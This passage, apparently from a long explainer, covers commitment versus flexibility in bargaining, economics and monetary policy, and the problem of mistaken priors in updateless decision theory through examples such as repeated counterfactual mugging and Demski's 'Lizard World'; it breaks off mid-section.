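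Its main example is an agreement between the United States and China to share future resources. Suppose that without a deal, one of them will gain a decisive advantage and control 10,000 units of resources, leaving the other with 1. Both care equally about every tenfold increase, so their utility is the base-10 logarithm of what they have, which is 4 for the winner and 0 for the loser. If each is equally likely to win, the expected utility of no deal is 2, the same as a guaranteed 100 units. An even split would give each of them 5,000 units.

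The gain from a deal shrinks as one side pulls ahead:

| Chance that the US would win | Least the US would accept | Least China would accept | Left over to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 0.9 | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 0.95 | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,689 |
| 0.99 | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

Both sides prefer an even split to no deal when the chance of a US victory is between about 8% and 92%. Outside that range a deal is still possible, but it has to favor the side more likely to win.

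Forethought also shows that waiting reduces the expected gain whatever the current odds. Neither side can expect the odds to move in its favor, because if it did, its current estimate should already be higher. Suppose the US has an 80% chance of winning, and news will soon change this to 70% or 90% with equal probability. The amount left over is about 8,409 units now and will be 9,353 or 6,016 after the news, an average of about 7,685. The leader might still want to hold out for better terms, but the other side can offer it a larger share to settle now.

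If two powers agree that whichever wins will give the other half of its resources, the winner ends up in much the same position as an agent that has seen Omega's coin land heads. It gains nothing by handing over the resources, and it agreed to do so only because it might have lost. Two updateless powers that chose their policies when each had an even chance of winning could keep the agreement without enforcement, if each correctly expected that the other would have kept it too. But a power that committed to its prior only after its chance of winning had reached 95% would not have agreed to an even split.

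Forethought considers several ways ordinary governments could enforce an agreement. The two sides could grow at the same pace, so that neither gains a decisive lead, or they could jointly build AI systems with the power to punish violations. Forethought is fairly unsure whether any of this would work, though more hopeful than not. A temporary agreement would be less risky, but both sides might then race to be the stronger one when it expired.

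Uncertainty about theories can also make deals possible. Forethought gives the example of two mathematicians, one whose work depends on a conjecture being true and one whose work depends on it being false. They can agree that whoever turns out to be right will pay the other. This is much like the pi mugging, except that there is no Omega and both parties know the terms in advance.

People can make such deals about moral questions too. Suppose Ava thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain moral theory is correct, and that if it is, resources will do 100 times as much good. Ben values resources equally either way, and each of them will have 50 units whatever happens. Ben agrees to give Ava all 50 of his units if the theory is correct, and Ava agrees to give Ben 6 of hers if it isn't. The good Ava expects to do rises from 545 to about 1,040, and Ben's expected holdings rise from 50 units to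 50.4. Once the question is settled, one of them will have no reason to make the deal.

Forethought mainly worries that people would make enormous decisions before they were wise enough. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave its citizens vouchers for shares of the national wealth. Most people didn't understand what the vouchers might be worth and sold them for very little, and a few insiders became extremely rich. Someone who signs away future resources before an intelligence explosion could make the same mistake and have no way of earning them back.

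To guard against this, Forethought suggests testing whether people understand a deal before they enter it. Later judges could also cancel deals that were unwise given what people knew at the time, but uphold those that merely turned out badly. Macé and colleagues defend their proposal for revising priors in a similar way. They argue that an agent gives up no expected value by dropping a commitment if it does what would have been best under the prior it should have had from the start.

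A simpler safeguard is to limit how much anyone can commit, for instance to 10% of their future resources. In the example with the two powers, this would preserve much of the benefit. If the winner gave up a tenth of its 10,000 units, it would keep 9,000 and the loser would have 1,001. With an even chance of winning, each side would value this deal as much as a guaranteed 3,000 units, compared with 100 for no deal and 5,000 for an even split.

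## What has economics found about commitment and flexibility?

A limit on how much freedom anyone can sign away is a compromise between commitment and flexibility. Economists have studied such compromises since the 1970s, mostly for governments, central banks and people saving for retirement. In simple models, they can calculate how much freedom an agent should leave itself.

### The value of binding oneself

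Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that a government can do badly by always choosing the best action available at the time. One of their examples is a flood plain where it would be best if nobody built houses. Once the houses are there, the government's best action is to protect them with dams and levees. People foresee this, so they build, and the government has to pay for the dams. If it could bind itself to leave the houses unprotected, nobody would build them. Patents pose a similar problem. Once an invention exists, it is most efficient to let everyone copy it, but people have less reason to invent if they expect the government to allow this.

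Their main example is inflation. In their model, unemployment falls below its usual level only when inflation is higher than people expected. Using round numbers, suppose unemployment is 5 plus expected inflation minus actual inflation, all in percent. The government wants to minimize the square of inflation plus the square of unemployment.

| Situation | Inflation | Unemployment | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
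| People expect no inflation, and the government keeps its word | 0 | 5 | 25 |
| People expect no inflation, and the government surprises them | 2.5 | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| People expect the government to do whatever is best at the time | 5 | 5 | 50 |

If people expect no inflation, the government does best to surprise them with some. People know this, so the inflation they expect rises until it reaches 5%, where the government no longer has a reason to surprise them. Unemployment is then the same as if the government had kept its promise of no inflation, but inflation is 5%.

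The government's aims don't change in this example, and everyone may share them. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, points out that the result was surprising because it holds even in a society of identical households with identical tastes. The problem arises because people predict what the government will do, much as Omega predicts the agent. Kydland and Prescott recommend simple rules, so that everyone can see when a policymaker breaks one. They also suggest that Congress could require a two-year delay before changes to the rules take effect.

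### The value of keeping options open

In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher gave a reason to delay irreversible decisions, such as developing wild land. Imagine a dam that will turn out to be worth either 10 or −6, with equal probability, and a study that will settle the question within a year. Building now has an expected value of 2. But if a year's delay reduces the dam's value by 1, waiting for the study and building only after a good result has an expected value of 0.5 × 9 = 4.5.

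David Kreps studied a more general preference for flexibility in 1979. Someone choosing a restaurant today for a meal next week may prefer one with a longer menu, because they don't know what they will want to eat. Amador, Werning and Angeletos write in *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (2006) that Kreps showed one can always represent such preferences as uncertainty about future tastes.

As with the plan to study medicine, an agent could commit today to build the dam only if the result is good. Commitment and flexibility conflict when a later self will learn something useful but can't be trusted to use it well.

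### Capping a later choice

A small example shows how to balance commitment and flexibility. The right action is either 0 or 4, with equal probability. A later self will find out which, but it always wants to go *b* units too far. The earlier self doesn't know which action is right, but it can restrict the later self's choice in advance. Its loss is the square of the error.

| Rule | Average loss if *b* = 1 | Average loss if *b* = 3 |
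|---|---|---|
| Always take action 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Choose freely | 1 | 9 |
| Choose anything up to 4 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

When *b* = 1, the later self's knowledge helps more than its bias hurts, so letting it choose freely is better than fixing the action in advance. Capping the action at 4 is better still, because the later self then takes 4 instead of 5 when 4 is right, and still takes 1 when 0 is right.

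With *b* = 3, the bias is too large for a cap of 4 to be best. That cap still prevents overshooting when the right action is 4, but the later self takes 3 when it should take 0. The best cap is 2, which amounts to a fixed action because the later self always wants at least 3 and so always takes 2. The cap of 4 beats this fixed action as long as *b* is below about 2.8.

Other restrictions can work better than any cap. With *b* = 1, the earlier self could allow only the actions 0 and 4. The later self would then pick the right one every time, because even when 0 is right and it wants 1, 0 is closer to 1 than 4 is. With *b* = 3, allowing only 1 and a little over 5 reduces the loss to about 1. A gap in the menu discourages the later self from overshooting by a little, but the gap works this well only because there are two possible right actions.

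### Savings floors and inflation caps

Amador and colleagues studied the same problem for a person who divides an income between spending now and saving. Let *c* be the amount spent, *k* the amount saved, and θ the person's present need, which varies and which only the later self can observe. The two selves want to maximize different things:

Earlier self: the expected value of θU(*c*) + W(*k*)

Later self: θU(*c*) + βW(*k*), with β below 1

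Here U and W measure the benefits of spending and saving. The smaller β is, the more the later self neglects the future. The earlier self can remove any options from the later self's budget. If outsiders could verify the need, the two could sign a contract specifying the right savings for each level of need.

Under a condition on how needs are distributed, the best restriction is a minimum level of savings, with free choice above it. The reason for a minimum is clearest when needs are very high. A later self with need θ spends as much as an unbiased person with need θ/β would. If θ/β is higher than any need that could occur, no need would justify that spending, so the earlier self gains nothing by allowing it. The minimum should be a little stricter than this argument alone implies.

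For example, if U and W are logarithms and needs are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5, their formula gives these floors:

| β | Minimum savings, as a share of income | Probability that the floor binds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 42% | 27% |
| 0.8 | 44% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 48% | 86% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 100% |

As the later self becomes more biased, the floor rises and binds more often. At β = 0.5, the later self always saves half, the amount the earlier self would choose if it knew nothing about the need.

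The condition requires, roughly, that high needs do not become rare too quickly as θ rises. When the bias is small, almost every distribution satisfies it. When the condition fails, the earlier self can improve on a simple floor by also removing some options above it, as with the menu of 0 and 4. Ambrus and Egorov corrected two of the original results in *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*. They showed that the best rule may require the person to burn money, meaning to waste part of it, even in the state of greatest need.

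A savings floor could be a pension or an account that doesn't allow early withdrawals. Amador and colleagues also apply their results to spending caps for governments that value public spending more than citizens do.

Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe (2005), in *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy*, reached a similar conclusion about central banks. The bank has private information about the economy, which is a reason to give it some freedom, but it is also tempted to stimulate the economy with unexpected inflation. The best rule is a legal cap on inflation, and the bank should have less freedom the stronger this temptation is, sometimes none.

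### When the best rule depends on history

These results become more complicated when today's need helps predict tomorrow's. *Fiscal Rules and Discretion Under Persistent Shocks* (Halac and Yared, 2014) studies this case for the rules that governments use to limit their own spending and debt. The number of countries with such rules rose from 7 in 1990 to 80 in 2009.

In Halac and Yared's model, the need for public spending is high or low in each period, and only the government can observe it. The government weighs the present and the future properly before it learns the need, but gives the present too much weight afterward. They compare a rule chosen once, at the beginning, with one that the government chooses again each period before it learns that period's need.

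If needs in different periods are independent, the two approaches give the same rule. If needs persist, the best rule at the beginning includes a strange threat that high spending today will lead to excessively loose limits tomorrow. This discourages a government with a low need today from pretending that its need is high. Its need will probably be low tomorrow too, so it expects to lose more from overspending then than a government with a high need today does.

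One can calculate the size of this effect from their three-period example, in which spending matters 1.5 times as much when the need is high. If the need has an 80% chance of staying the same from one period to the next, the best savings requirement for the middle period, after a period of high need, is about 46.3% of the government's remaining resources. Lowering it by one percentage point reduces welfare by about 0.001 units for a government that really had a high need and by about 0.005, five times as much, for one that only pretended to.

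Once a government with a truly high need reaches the next period, it would prefer to tighten the limits again. The only reason to leave them loose is what it would have done if its need had been low. It is much like an agent that has seen heads and must decide whether to pay Omega. If needs were independent from one period to the next, looser limits would hurt honest and dishonest governments equally, so threatening to loosen them would serve no purpose. The government could then choose a new rule each period without losing anything, just as an agent can safely update when its branches don't interact.

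The best rule also depends on needs further back. If the need two periods ago was low, the need one period ago was more likely to be low too. This makes the threat more valuable, so the limits should be even looser if the need one period ago was high. In the long run, following such a rule can force the government to borrow as much as it can and leave it destitute, even though the rule was the best one available at the beginning.

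### The timeless perspective

The governments in these models choose their rules at some particular time, and the best rule can depend on when that is. In 1999, the economist Michael Woodford proposed a way to avoid this, called the timeless perspective. Woodford (2010), in *Optimal Monetary Stabilization Policy*, explains it using a model in which firms set prices partly according to the inflation they expect:

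inflation = κ × output gap + β × expected inflation next quarter + shock.

The output gap is the difference between actual output and what the economy would produce if all prices adjusted freely. The number κ measures how strongly the gap affects inflation, and β now measures how much the next quarter counts. The shock is anything else that raises prices, such as a jump in costs. The central bank wants to keep both inflation and the output gap close to zero, and its loss in each quarter is inflation² + λ × gap².

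For round numbers, let κ and λ be 0.5 and β be 1, and let a single shock of 1 hit the economy in quarter 0. A bank that decides afresh each quarter, which economists call discretion, gets different results from a bank that can commit itself in quarter 0:

| Quarter | Inflation under discretion | Output gap under discretion | Inflation under commitment | Output gap under commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
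| 0 | 0.67 | −0.67 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | −0.125 | −0.125 |
| Total loss, all quarters | 0.67 | | 0.5 | |

The committed bank promises a mild slump with falling prices after the shock. Firms that expect this raise their prices less in quarter 0, which reduces the total loss by one-fourth. By quarter 1, the promise has already had its effect, and the bank could bring inflation and the output gap straight to zero, but it has to go through with the slump anyway.

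The same thing can happen after a financial crisis in which interest rates can't go low enough. Woodford describes a simulated crisis that lasts 15 quarters. The best plan keeps interest rates at zero for another year after the crisis ends, because people spend more during the crisis if they expect a boom afterward.

With these round numbers, the committed bank follows a simple rule from quarter 1 onward:

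inflation = −(this quarter's gap − last quarter's gap).

In quarter 0, however, the bank ignores the previous quarter's gap and sets inflation equal to minus the current gap. It does this because firms have already formed their earlier expectations, so it gains nothing by acting as they might have hoped. If the bank wants output above its normal level, this exception lets it create a burst of inflation while promising never to do so again. The bank would have the same reason to make an exception in any later quarter, so *What Is the Proper Perspective for Monetary Policy Optimality?* calls such a plan "strategically incoherent".

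The timeless perspective removes the exception. The bank follows the rule it would have wanted to commit itself to "at a date far in the past" (Woodford, quoted in Dennis (2010), *When is Discretion Superior to Timeless Perspective Policymaking?*), but it still responds to everything that has happened since. Dennis reports that Norway's central bank has used this approach to construct its published interest rate forecasts.

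Woodford's main argument for timeless rules is about how a central bank should revise its model of the economy, as any bank can be expected to do. If the bank made a new commitment with a new exception at each revision, people would expect a burst of inflation every time. The bank would also have an incentive to revise its model constantly, which would make its commitments no better than discretion. If it chooses a timeless rule for each new model, it gains nothing from trivial revisions but can still respond to real discoveries.

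The rule also doesn't require policymakers to list a policy for every possible shock, because it relates inflation to changes in the output gap whatever shocks have occurred. Woodford notes that policymakers can't describe every possible situation far in advance, although they know a great deal about a situation once it arises.

With the round numbers, an equivalent rule is to keep the sum of the log price level and the output gap constant. (Inflation is the change in the log price level.) A bank that follows this version makes up for past misses. Woodford cites studies that found this limits the damage when the bank uses a faulty model, because firms set their prices expecting the bank to correct its errors.

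### When discretion does better

A bank that adopts the timeless rule starts by acting as if it had already promised to follow it, although it made no such promise. In the example with round numbers, the total loss under the rule is 0.5 + 0.5*g*², where *g* is the output gap in the quarter before the shock. If *g* is zero, the rule does as well as full commitment. If *g* is −1, the bank has to keep the gap at −1 for another quarter, and the total loss is 1, compared with 0.67 under discretion. Discretion does better whenever *g* is above about 0.58 or below about −0.58.

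If the bank had made the promise earlier, it would have benefited from lower inflation in the previous quarter. A bank that has only just adopted the rule bears the rule's downside without having had that benefit, though it still benefits from what firms expect in later quarters.

Dennis found the same pattern in a model with continuing random shocks. For the values used there, full commitment did 4.3% better than discretion. The timeless rule matched full commitment if the previous output gap was zero, but did worse than discretion if the gap was above about 0.5%. Even when Dennis averaged over the likely starting gaps, discretion could do better than the timeless rule. This happened mostly when the bank gave a lot of weight to output, or when inflation responded only weakly to output, so that the bank needed large swings in output to control inflation. Dennis (2001) had already pointed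 out, in *Precommitment, the Timeless Perspective, and Policymaking from Behind a Veil of Uncertainty*, that a timeless policy need not beat discretion and that there can be more than one such policy.

Sauer (2010), in *Discretion Rather Than Rules?*, describes commitment as trading short-run costs for long-run gains. The gains come from expectations, so they shrink when people care less about the future. Sauer proves that discretion does better if people are impatient enough, unless prices are perfectly flexible or the central bank cares only about inflation. But McCallum and Nelson (2000), in *Timeless Perspectives vs. Discretionary Monetary Policy In Forward-Looking Models*, found that the timeless approach did at least as well as discretion in every case they examined. They compared long-run averages, which give no special weight to the costs of the first few quarters.

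Other critics compared Woodford's rule with different fixed rules. Andrew Blake in 2001, and Christian Jensen and Bennett McCallum in 2002, found that a bank could do better on average by multiplying last quarter's gap by β in the rule. If β were 0.99, the bank would count 99% of that gap. *Optimal Monetary Policy Rules from a Timeless Perspective* gives a formal justification for such alternatives.

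Woodford replies that these comparisons average over the starting conditions each rule would produce in the long run, so a rule can look better because it gets a more favorable start. Woodford's own rule is best for a bank that imagines starting from a gap of zero. Neither side uses the gap the bank actually faces. Even when everyone agrees about how the economy works, telling the bank to choose as if it were long ago does not settle which standpoint to use. The practical difference here is small, since the two rules are almost the same when β is close to 1.

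### How an updateless agent differs

In the models of savings floors, inflation caps and fiscal rules, the later self has a bias that the earlier self lacks, and economists judge the results by the earlier self's aims. An updateless agent has the same utilities before and after it learns something. If its branches don't interact, its later self is just better informed, as if *b* were zero in the capped choice, so restricting it can only do harm.

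If branches do interact, an updating agent can look a little like the biased later self, because it ignores how its actions affect other branches, much as Kydland and Prescott's government ignores how its policy affected earlier expectations. The earlier self can calculate the right cap because it knows *b*, but how much the updating agent's ignored effects matter depends on the prior.

The earlier selves in these models often give up some flexibility because they have to restrict a later self whose information they can't check. An updateless agent carries out its own plan, so it can prescribe 0 when 0 is right and 4 when 4 is right, and lose nothing, unless its planning is limited, as in the model with four dates.

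Woodford's bank is closer to an updateless agent, because it follows the plan it would have chosen at an earlier time and its aims never change. But it sets aside only the conditions it starts from, and it replaces its model of the economy whenever it finds a better one, whereas an updateless agent also keeps its old probabilities. Most of these models also assume that both the rule-setter and the public know the true odds of each shock, so they offer little guidance to an agent whose prior may be wrong.

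## What happens when the early prior is mistaken?

If an updateless agent chose its policy because of a mistaken prior, it may keep following that policy long after it learns the truth, a problem called lock-in. Demski gives two examples in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*. In one, the agent pays forever because of a single coin toss, and in the other, it tries to please creatures it knows it will never meet.

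### Paying every week for the same coin

Omega tosses its coin once, the coin lands heads, and the agent pays $100. A week later Omega comes back, says it is still using the same toss, and asks for another $100. It will return every week forever. If the coin had landed tails, Omega would have paid a prize in every week for which it predicted the agent would pay after heads. Demski uses a prize of $10,000, but the argument also works with the $1,000 used so far.

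The agent's prior still gives heads and tails a probability of 0.5 each, so being disposed to pay has an expected value of $450 a week. Demski assumes that the agent discounts later money, which keeps the total finite. If a dollar next week is worth 99.9% of a dollar today, then under the prior always paying is worth $450 / 0.001 = $450,000, never paying is worth nothing, and paying only in some weeks is worth something in between. The agent therefore always pays, and after ten years it has handed over about $52,000.

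Demski suspects that many people who would pay once would feel foolish by the hundredth week, especially if Omega used a digit of pi. Feeling foolish doesn't show that the agent made a mistake. One commenter compared the case to a single mugging in which Omega asks for a recurring payment, and Dai saw nothing wrong with continuing to pay. If 0.5 was the right probability, the hundredth payment is as good a deal as the first. Demski later conceded that the example probably persuades only people who already agree.

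Repetition makes a wrong prior more expensive. If the coin was weighted and the right probability for heads was 0.95, paying was worth −$45 a week, and paying forever was worth −$45,000. The agent won't discover the error from Omega's visits, because Omega never tosses the coin again. It might learn about the weighting another way, but it may keep paying anyway.

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, describe a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Omega lets the agent watch some practice tosses before the real one, then asks for $10 after heads or offers a $100 prize after tails. Suppose ten practice tosses all land heads. The probability of another head is 11/12, slightly above the 10/11 at which paying stops being worthwhile. As with MBlume's marble, this evidence counts only if both branches share it. So the agent should refuse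 if Omega predicts what it would do after those same ten tosses, but pay if Omega averages over everything the practice tosses might have shown.

In the averaging version, the agent believes the coin is heavily weighted toward heads and pays anyway. This is a good policy if such coins are fair on average, but a lasting mistake if most of them favor heads. Demski and colleagues say that, in general, an updateless agent behaves like an updating one unless it thinks it has a good reason not to. But the agent uses its prior to judge what counts as a good reason. In his 2024 essay, Demski replies to an imagined critic that a "prior reason" is not the same as a good reason.

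Early beliefs about mathematics can be especially bad. Demski and colleagues call the prior of an agent with limited computing power "terrible", because a logical inductor's early prices can be almost anything. Suppose the agent initially assigns probability 0.8 to 7 × 8 being 56 and 0.2 to it being 54. Omega asks for $100 every week if the answer is 56, and would have paid $1,000 every week if it were 54. By those beliefs, paying is worth 0.2 × $1,000 − 0.8 × $100 = $120 a week. The agent soon learns that the answer is 56 but keeps paying. Wyeth objects in *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* that an agent could follow a stupid strategy forever because it was once wrong about math, and would not build a robot that way.

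### Lizard World

In all these cases, the agent at least has a prior about the problem it faces. Discussions of decision theory usually assume this. When a story begins after the coin has landed heads, readers infer a 50-50 prior and attribute it to the agent. But a real agent has to learn which problem it faces. Demski points out that experience and good evidence are not enough for this, because the agent's prior must also contain nothing else that gives it a strong enough reason to act differently.

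Demski imagines a prior that gives some weight to the agent ending up in Lizard World instead of on Earth. The lizards approve of updating, and they richly reward anyone whose policy is to refuse counterfactual muggings on Earth. Let *w* be the prior weight of Lizard World and R the lizards' reward, with one unit of utility for each dollar. Since the disposition to pay on Earth is worth 450 in advance, the agent refuses if

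*w* × R > (1 − *w*) × 450.

| Weight of Lizard World | The agent refuses if the reward is above |
|---|---|
| 0.5 (Demski's example) | 450 |
| 0.1 | 4,050 |
| 0.001 | 449,550 |
| 0.000001 | 449,999,550 |

The agent may have lived on Earth for decades and be certain that no lizard will ever reward it, but that certainty doesn't change the weights in its prior, just as learning how Omega's coin landed doesn't.

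An updating agent on Earth would ignore Lizard World. Like the updateless agent, it would refuse to pay Omega, but only to save $100. The two agents behave differently if the lizards instead reward anyone who would burn $100 on Earth. The updating agent keeps its money, while an updateless agent that gives Lizard World a weight of 0.001 burns the $100 if the reward is worth more than $99,900.

Burning the money was a mistake if the prior gave Lizard World too much weight. If the agent really had one chance in a thousand of ending up there, burning it was a good gamble that the agent happened to lose.

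### Do updating agents have the same problem?

Dai replied that updating agents face strange hypotheses too. Such an agent might think it likely that a God who never otherwise intervenes will reward it after death for not eating apples, and so never eat one. Dai asked why a reasonable prior, which would give such worlds little weight, wouldn't solve both problems.

Demski agrees that the apple case is a problem, but thinks updateless agents are worse off because they face both kinds of hypothesis. For an updating agent, evidence can also count against a hypothesis about heaven, and a prior that favors simple hypotheses will give less weight to one with much arbitrary detail, such as a rule about apples. People can also correct the agent's estimates of how good outcomes would be. Evidence and correction don't reduce the prior weight of Lizard World, and Demski doubts that a preference for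 simplicity would do much to exclude it.

Evidence is a weaker defense than this suggests. If God never intervenes in this life, the agent will observe the same things it would if there were no God, so nothing it sees will count against the apple rule. The dogmatic priors that Leike and Hutter describe trap an updating agent in much the same way. But an updating agent only has to worry about strange hypotheses that fit what it has seen, so it can dismiss Lizard World because it can see that it is on Earth. An updateless agent needs sensible weights even for worlds like this that it has ruled out.

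Dai's suggestion of a reasonable prior would work if the weights were small enough compared with the rewards. A simplicity prior might ensure this, because a program for lizards that care about Earth has to specify Earth. Demski answers that the lizards might reward refusals in many worlds without singling out any of them. But if the agent's utility is bounded, the lizards have to divide a limited reward among all those worlds, which weakens their influence on what the agent does here.

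Suppose utility can't exceed a million. The prior gives Lizard World a weight of 0.001 and Earth 0.5, and divides the rest among 999 other worlds. Omega offers the same mugging on Earth and in each of the 999. If the lizards give the agent 1,000 units for each world in which it would refuse to pay, refusing on Earth has an expected gain of 0.001 × 1,000 = 1 unit and an expected loss of 0.5 × 450 = 225 units, so the agent pays there.

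But Demski notes that the lizards could reward only agents that refuse everywhere. If they offer the whole million on those terms, refusing everywhere gains 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 units and loses 0.999 × 450, or about 450, so the agent refuses in every world, including Earth. A limit of 400,000 would prevent this, since the lizards could then offer at most 400 units in expectation. However, the agent would also stop caring about real benefits above that limit.

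Another commenter suggested that strange worlds might cancel out, since for every world that rewards refusing, there may be another that rewards paying. Demski admitted overstating the problem but doubted that everything would cancel. Demski still expects that if an agent has a broad prior not designed to avoid the problem, there will be many situations in which imaginary worlds influence it more than what it knows about its own world.

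The larger the rewards, the more exact the cancellation has to be. Suppose Lizard World has a weight of 0.001, and an opposite world offers the same reward for paying. If the reward is a million, the agent pays Omega even if the opposite world has a weight of only 0.0006. If the reward is ten million, the opposite world needs a weight of at least about 0.000955, so the two weights have to match within 5%. A broad prior doesn't guarantee such a close match, and under a universal prior, a one-bit difference in program length would make one weight twice the other.

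Dai also thought that the examples had less to do with learning than with philosophy, which includes working out what our priors should contain. Demski agreed that the two are closely related. But an updateless agent needs the right answer before it fixes its prior.

### Can an agent think its own prior is mistaken?

Demski's imagined critic makes the more basic objection that an agent must trust its prior because, from its own point of view, that prior is the most accurate description of the world it can give. The critic appeals to *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (Levinstein 2017), which examines how much a credence is worth to someone who will have to act on it.

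Suppose Alice will be able to buy a bet that pays $2 if her team wins. She doesn't know the price yet, but it is equally likely to be anything between $0 and $2. Someone who acts on a credence of *y* buys the bet if the price is below 2*y* dollars. If Alice's own credence is *x*, she expects acting on *y* to gain her

2*xy* − *y*² dollars,

which is highest when *y* equals *x*. With a credence of 0.7, she expects to gain $0.49 by acting on it, but only $0.45 by acting on 0.5 or 0.9. Using a theorem by Schervish, Levinstein shows that her own credence also comes out best for other mixtures of future bets. It is strictly best as long as she thinks she might face a bet at any odds.

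So an agent that compares its prior with any other specific prior will prefer its own. Demski and colleagues prove a related result about agents that can rewrite themselves. They assume that an agent's effect on the world depends only on its behavior. Then for every policy that involves self-modification, another policy produces the same behavior without it and is equally valuable. An updateless agent that compares whole policies therefore never strictly prefers to rewrite itself.

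The proof is little comfort if the prior is wrong, because it measures every policy by the agent's own prior. An agent that gives Lizard World a weight of 0.5 is just as satisfied with its policy as one with a sensible prior. For agents that choose one action at a time, Demski and colleagues need stronger assumptions, so the theorem partly assumes the self-trust it is meant to establish. One assumption is that the agent can tell how good its later choices will be before it knows what they are, which they compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it.

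Levinstein's argument also leaves out some of the cases that matter most here, because it assumes that neither Alice's actions nor her credences affect whether the event happens. That assumption is reasonable when she bets on her team, but in counterfactual mugging, whether Omega hands over the prize depends on what the agent would do.

Demski's own answer is that the argument covers only beliefs that the agent can write down in full. Alice can consistently think that Bob's beliefs are better than hers if she doesn't know what they are. Levinstein makes the same allowance. Suppose Alice's team has a 75% chance of winning if Jake pitches and a 25% chance otherwise. Alice thinks Jake is as likely to pitch as not, so her credence in a win is 0.5. Bob has checked who is pitching. Alice expects to gain $0.25 from the bet if she acts on her own credence, and about $0.31 (the average of 0.75² and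 0.25²) if Bob decides for her. She should let Bob decide, even though she wouldn't replace 0.5 with any particular number.

*Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) defines deferring to someone as preferring to make any decision with that person's opinions instead of your own. You can defer in this sense without copying the person's exact credences. Suppose a forecaster is equally likely to give an event a credence of 0, 0.75 or 1, and the event happens 0%, 70% and 100% of the time in those cases. If you heard the forecaster say 0.75, your own credence should be 0.7. But if you choose in advance who will decide, you do at least as well by letting the forecaster decide, whatever odds the bet offers. At some odds the forecaster makes a bad bet after saying 0.75, but good decisions in the other two cases outweigh it.

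This kind of trust suits an agent's later self, which may know more but not be certain that it deserves trust. Dorst and colleagues find that the usual rule of adopting whatever credence the expert has leads to contradictions when experts are unsure of themselves in this way.

The critic replies that the agent still doesn't need to change its prior, because it can treat its later beliefs as another observation and plan how to respond to them. Demski objects that the later beliefs may be too large for the agent to plan around. Suppose they consist of prices for 1,000 statements, each a whole number of cents from 0 to 100. There are 101^1,000 possible lists of prices, a number with 2,005 digits. A logical inductor has this problem at every stage, because a sentence that lists all its current prices is far longer than any sentence it has priced so far.

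An agent can suspect that its prior is mistaken even if it can't name a better one. But it can't adopt its later beliefs as its prior, because they include the result of Omega's toss. It needs only its later self's estimate of how likely heads was before the toss.

We can't tell these two apart by accuracy alone, because the most accurate credence in heads is now 1. Demski therefore thinks choosing a prior for an updateless agent requires a standard besides accuracy. For coins, Demski suggests asking whether the toss fits naturally into a series that comes up heads about half the time, with no further pattern the agent could exploit. It is much harder to say what series Lizard World belongs to.

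### When is a decision problem a fair test?

An agent that refuses Omega on Earth because of the lizards does badly there, and either its prior or the updateless rule could be to blame. In 2026, Demski proposed a way to separate the two. Demski treats a decision problem as a test that any decision procedure can be put through. The problem is calibrated for a procedure if the probabilities given to the agent match what happens when that procedure makes the choices. Demski thinks it is unfair to give an agent false information and then fault the agent for its answer.

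A standard example in decision theory fails this test. A gene causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke, but smoking itself is harmless. The agent enjoys smoking and knows that smokers get cancer more often. If it follows CDT, it smokes. But if everyone in the problem follows CDT, everyone smokes, and smoking no longer indicates who has the gene. The statistics are then false for these agents, so the problem as described is inconsistent when its agents follow CDT.

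Counterfactual mugging passes the test if calibration means that the agent's probabilities are right given each observation it might make. Omega can still imagine the agent seeing heads when the coin has landed tails. Demski also considers a stricter version, which requires the agent's beliefs to be right every time anyone consults it, even in Omega's imagination. An agent that sees heads would then have to allow that Omega might only be imagining it. This version favors updating agents. Demski leans toward the looser version because it seems to cover more problems, but might be persuaded that both cover the same ones.

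Under the looser version, an updateless agent gets the highest possible average in any calibrated problem, provided its prior matches the problem's probabilities. But the agent has to supply that prior itself. Suppose it may face Omega with either a fair coin or one that lands heads 95% of the time, and after the toss its beliefs record only that the coin landed heads. Paying was the better policy only if the coin was fair. A rule based only on the agent's current beliefs gives the same answer in both cases, so it can't be best in both. Demski counts the need for a prior as a real disadvantage of being updateless. CDT and EDT need only current beliefs, though they may be optimal in fewer problems.

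By this standard, an Earth without lizards is not a fair test of an updateless agent whose prior gives Lizard World a weight of 0.5. The agent would have done well if half of such agents really had ended up among lizards. So the updateless rule isn't to blame for the agent's poor result, though that doesn't get the agent any more money.

David Lewis rejected a similar restriction, arguing that decision theory should also guide people who are only partly rational, such as those who don't know themselves well. Demski replies that someone designing an agent has no reason to build in a flaw on purpose. That is fair for self-knowledge, but a designer can easily give an agent a bad prior by accident. Demski accepts that agents can be deeply wrong about their circumstances and that updating by Bayes' rule doesn't always correct them, so he would give up calibration only in exchange for a more realistic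 guarantee that the agent will learn. But an updateless agent with Lizard World in its prior could learn everything about Earth and still act to please the lizards.

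## Can the agent change its prior later?

An agent that learned which world it lived in before fixing its prior could leave the lizards out of that prior. But it would still have to stop learning at some point, and its prior would keep any mistakes it had made by then. It could instead keep updating its prior, but always let it lag behind its current knowledge.

### A standpoint that lags behind

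Demski describes such an agent in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*. Let P0 be its first prior, and let P*t* be that prior conditioned on everything it has observed by time *t*. The agent satisfies a condition called Eventual Learning if, at each time *t*, it follows the policy with the highest expected value under P*f*(*t*), where *f* grows without limit. This *f* resembles the one in policy selection, but it counts observations instead of stages of calculation.

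Suppose *f*(*t*) = *t*/2, with time in weeks, so a fact learned in week 10 becomes part of the agent's standpoint in week 20. Suppose also that Omega's toss in the repeated mugging lands heads in week 10. From week 10 to week 19, the agent's standpoint predates the toss, so it pays. In week 20 its standpoint includes the result, and it stops, having paid $1,000. If the coin had landed tails, Omega would have predicted this behavior and paid the agent $10,000 over the same ten weeks. Before the toss, the behavior therefore had an expected value of $4,500.

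Other schedules give different results (ignoring discounting):

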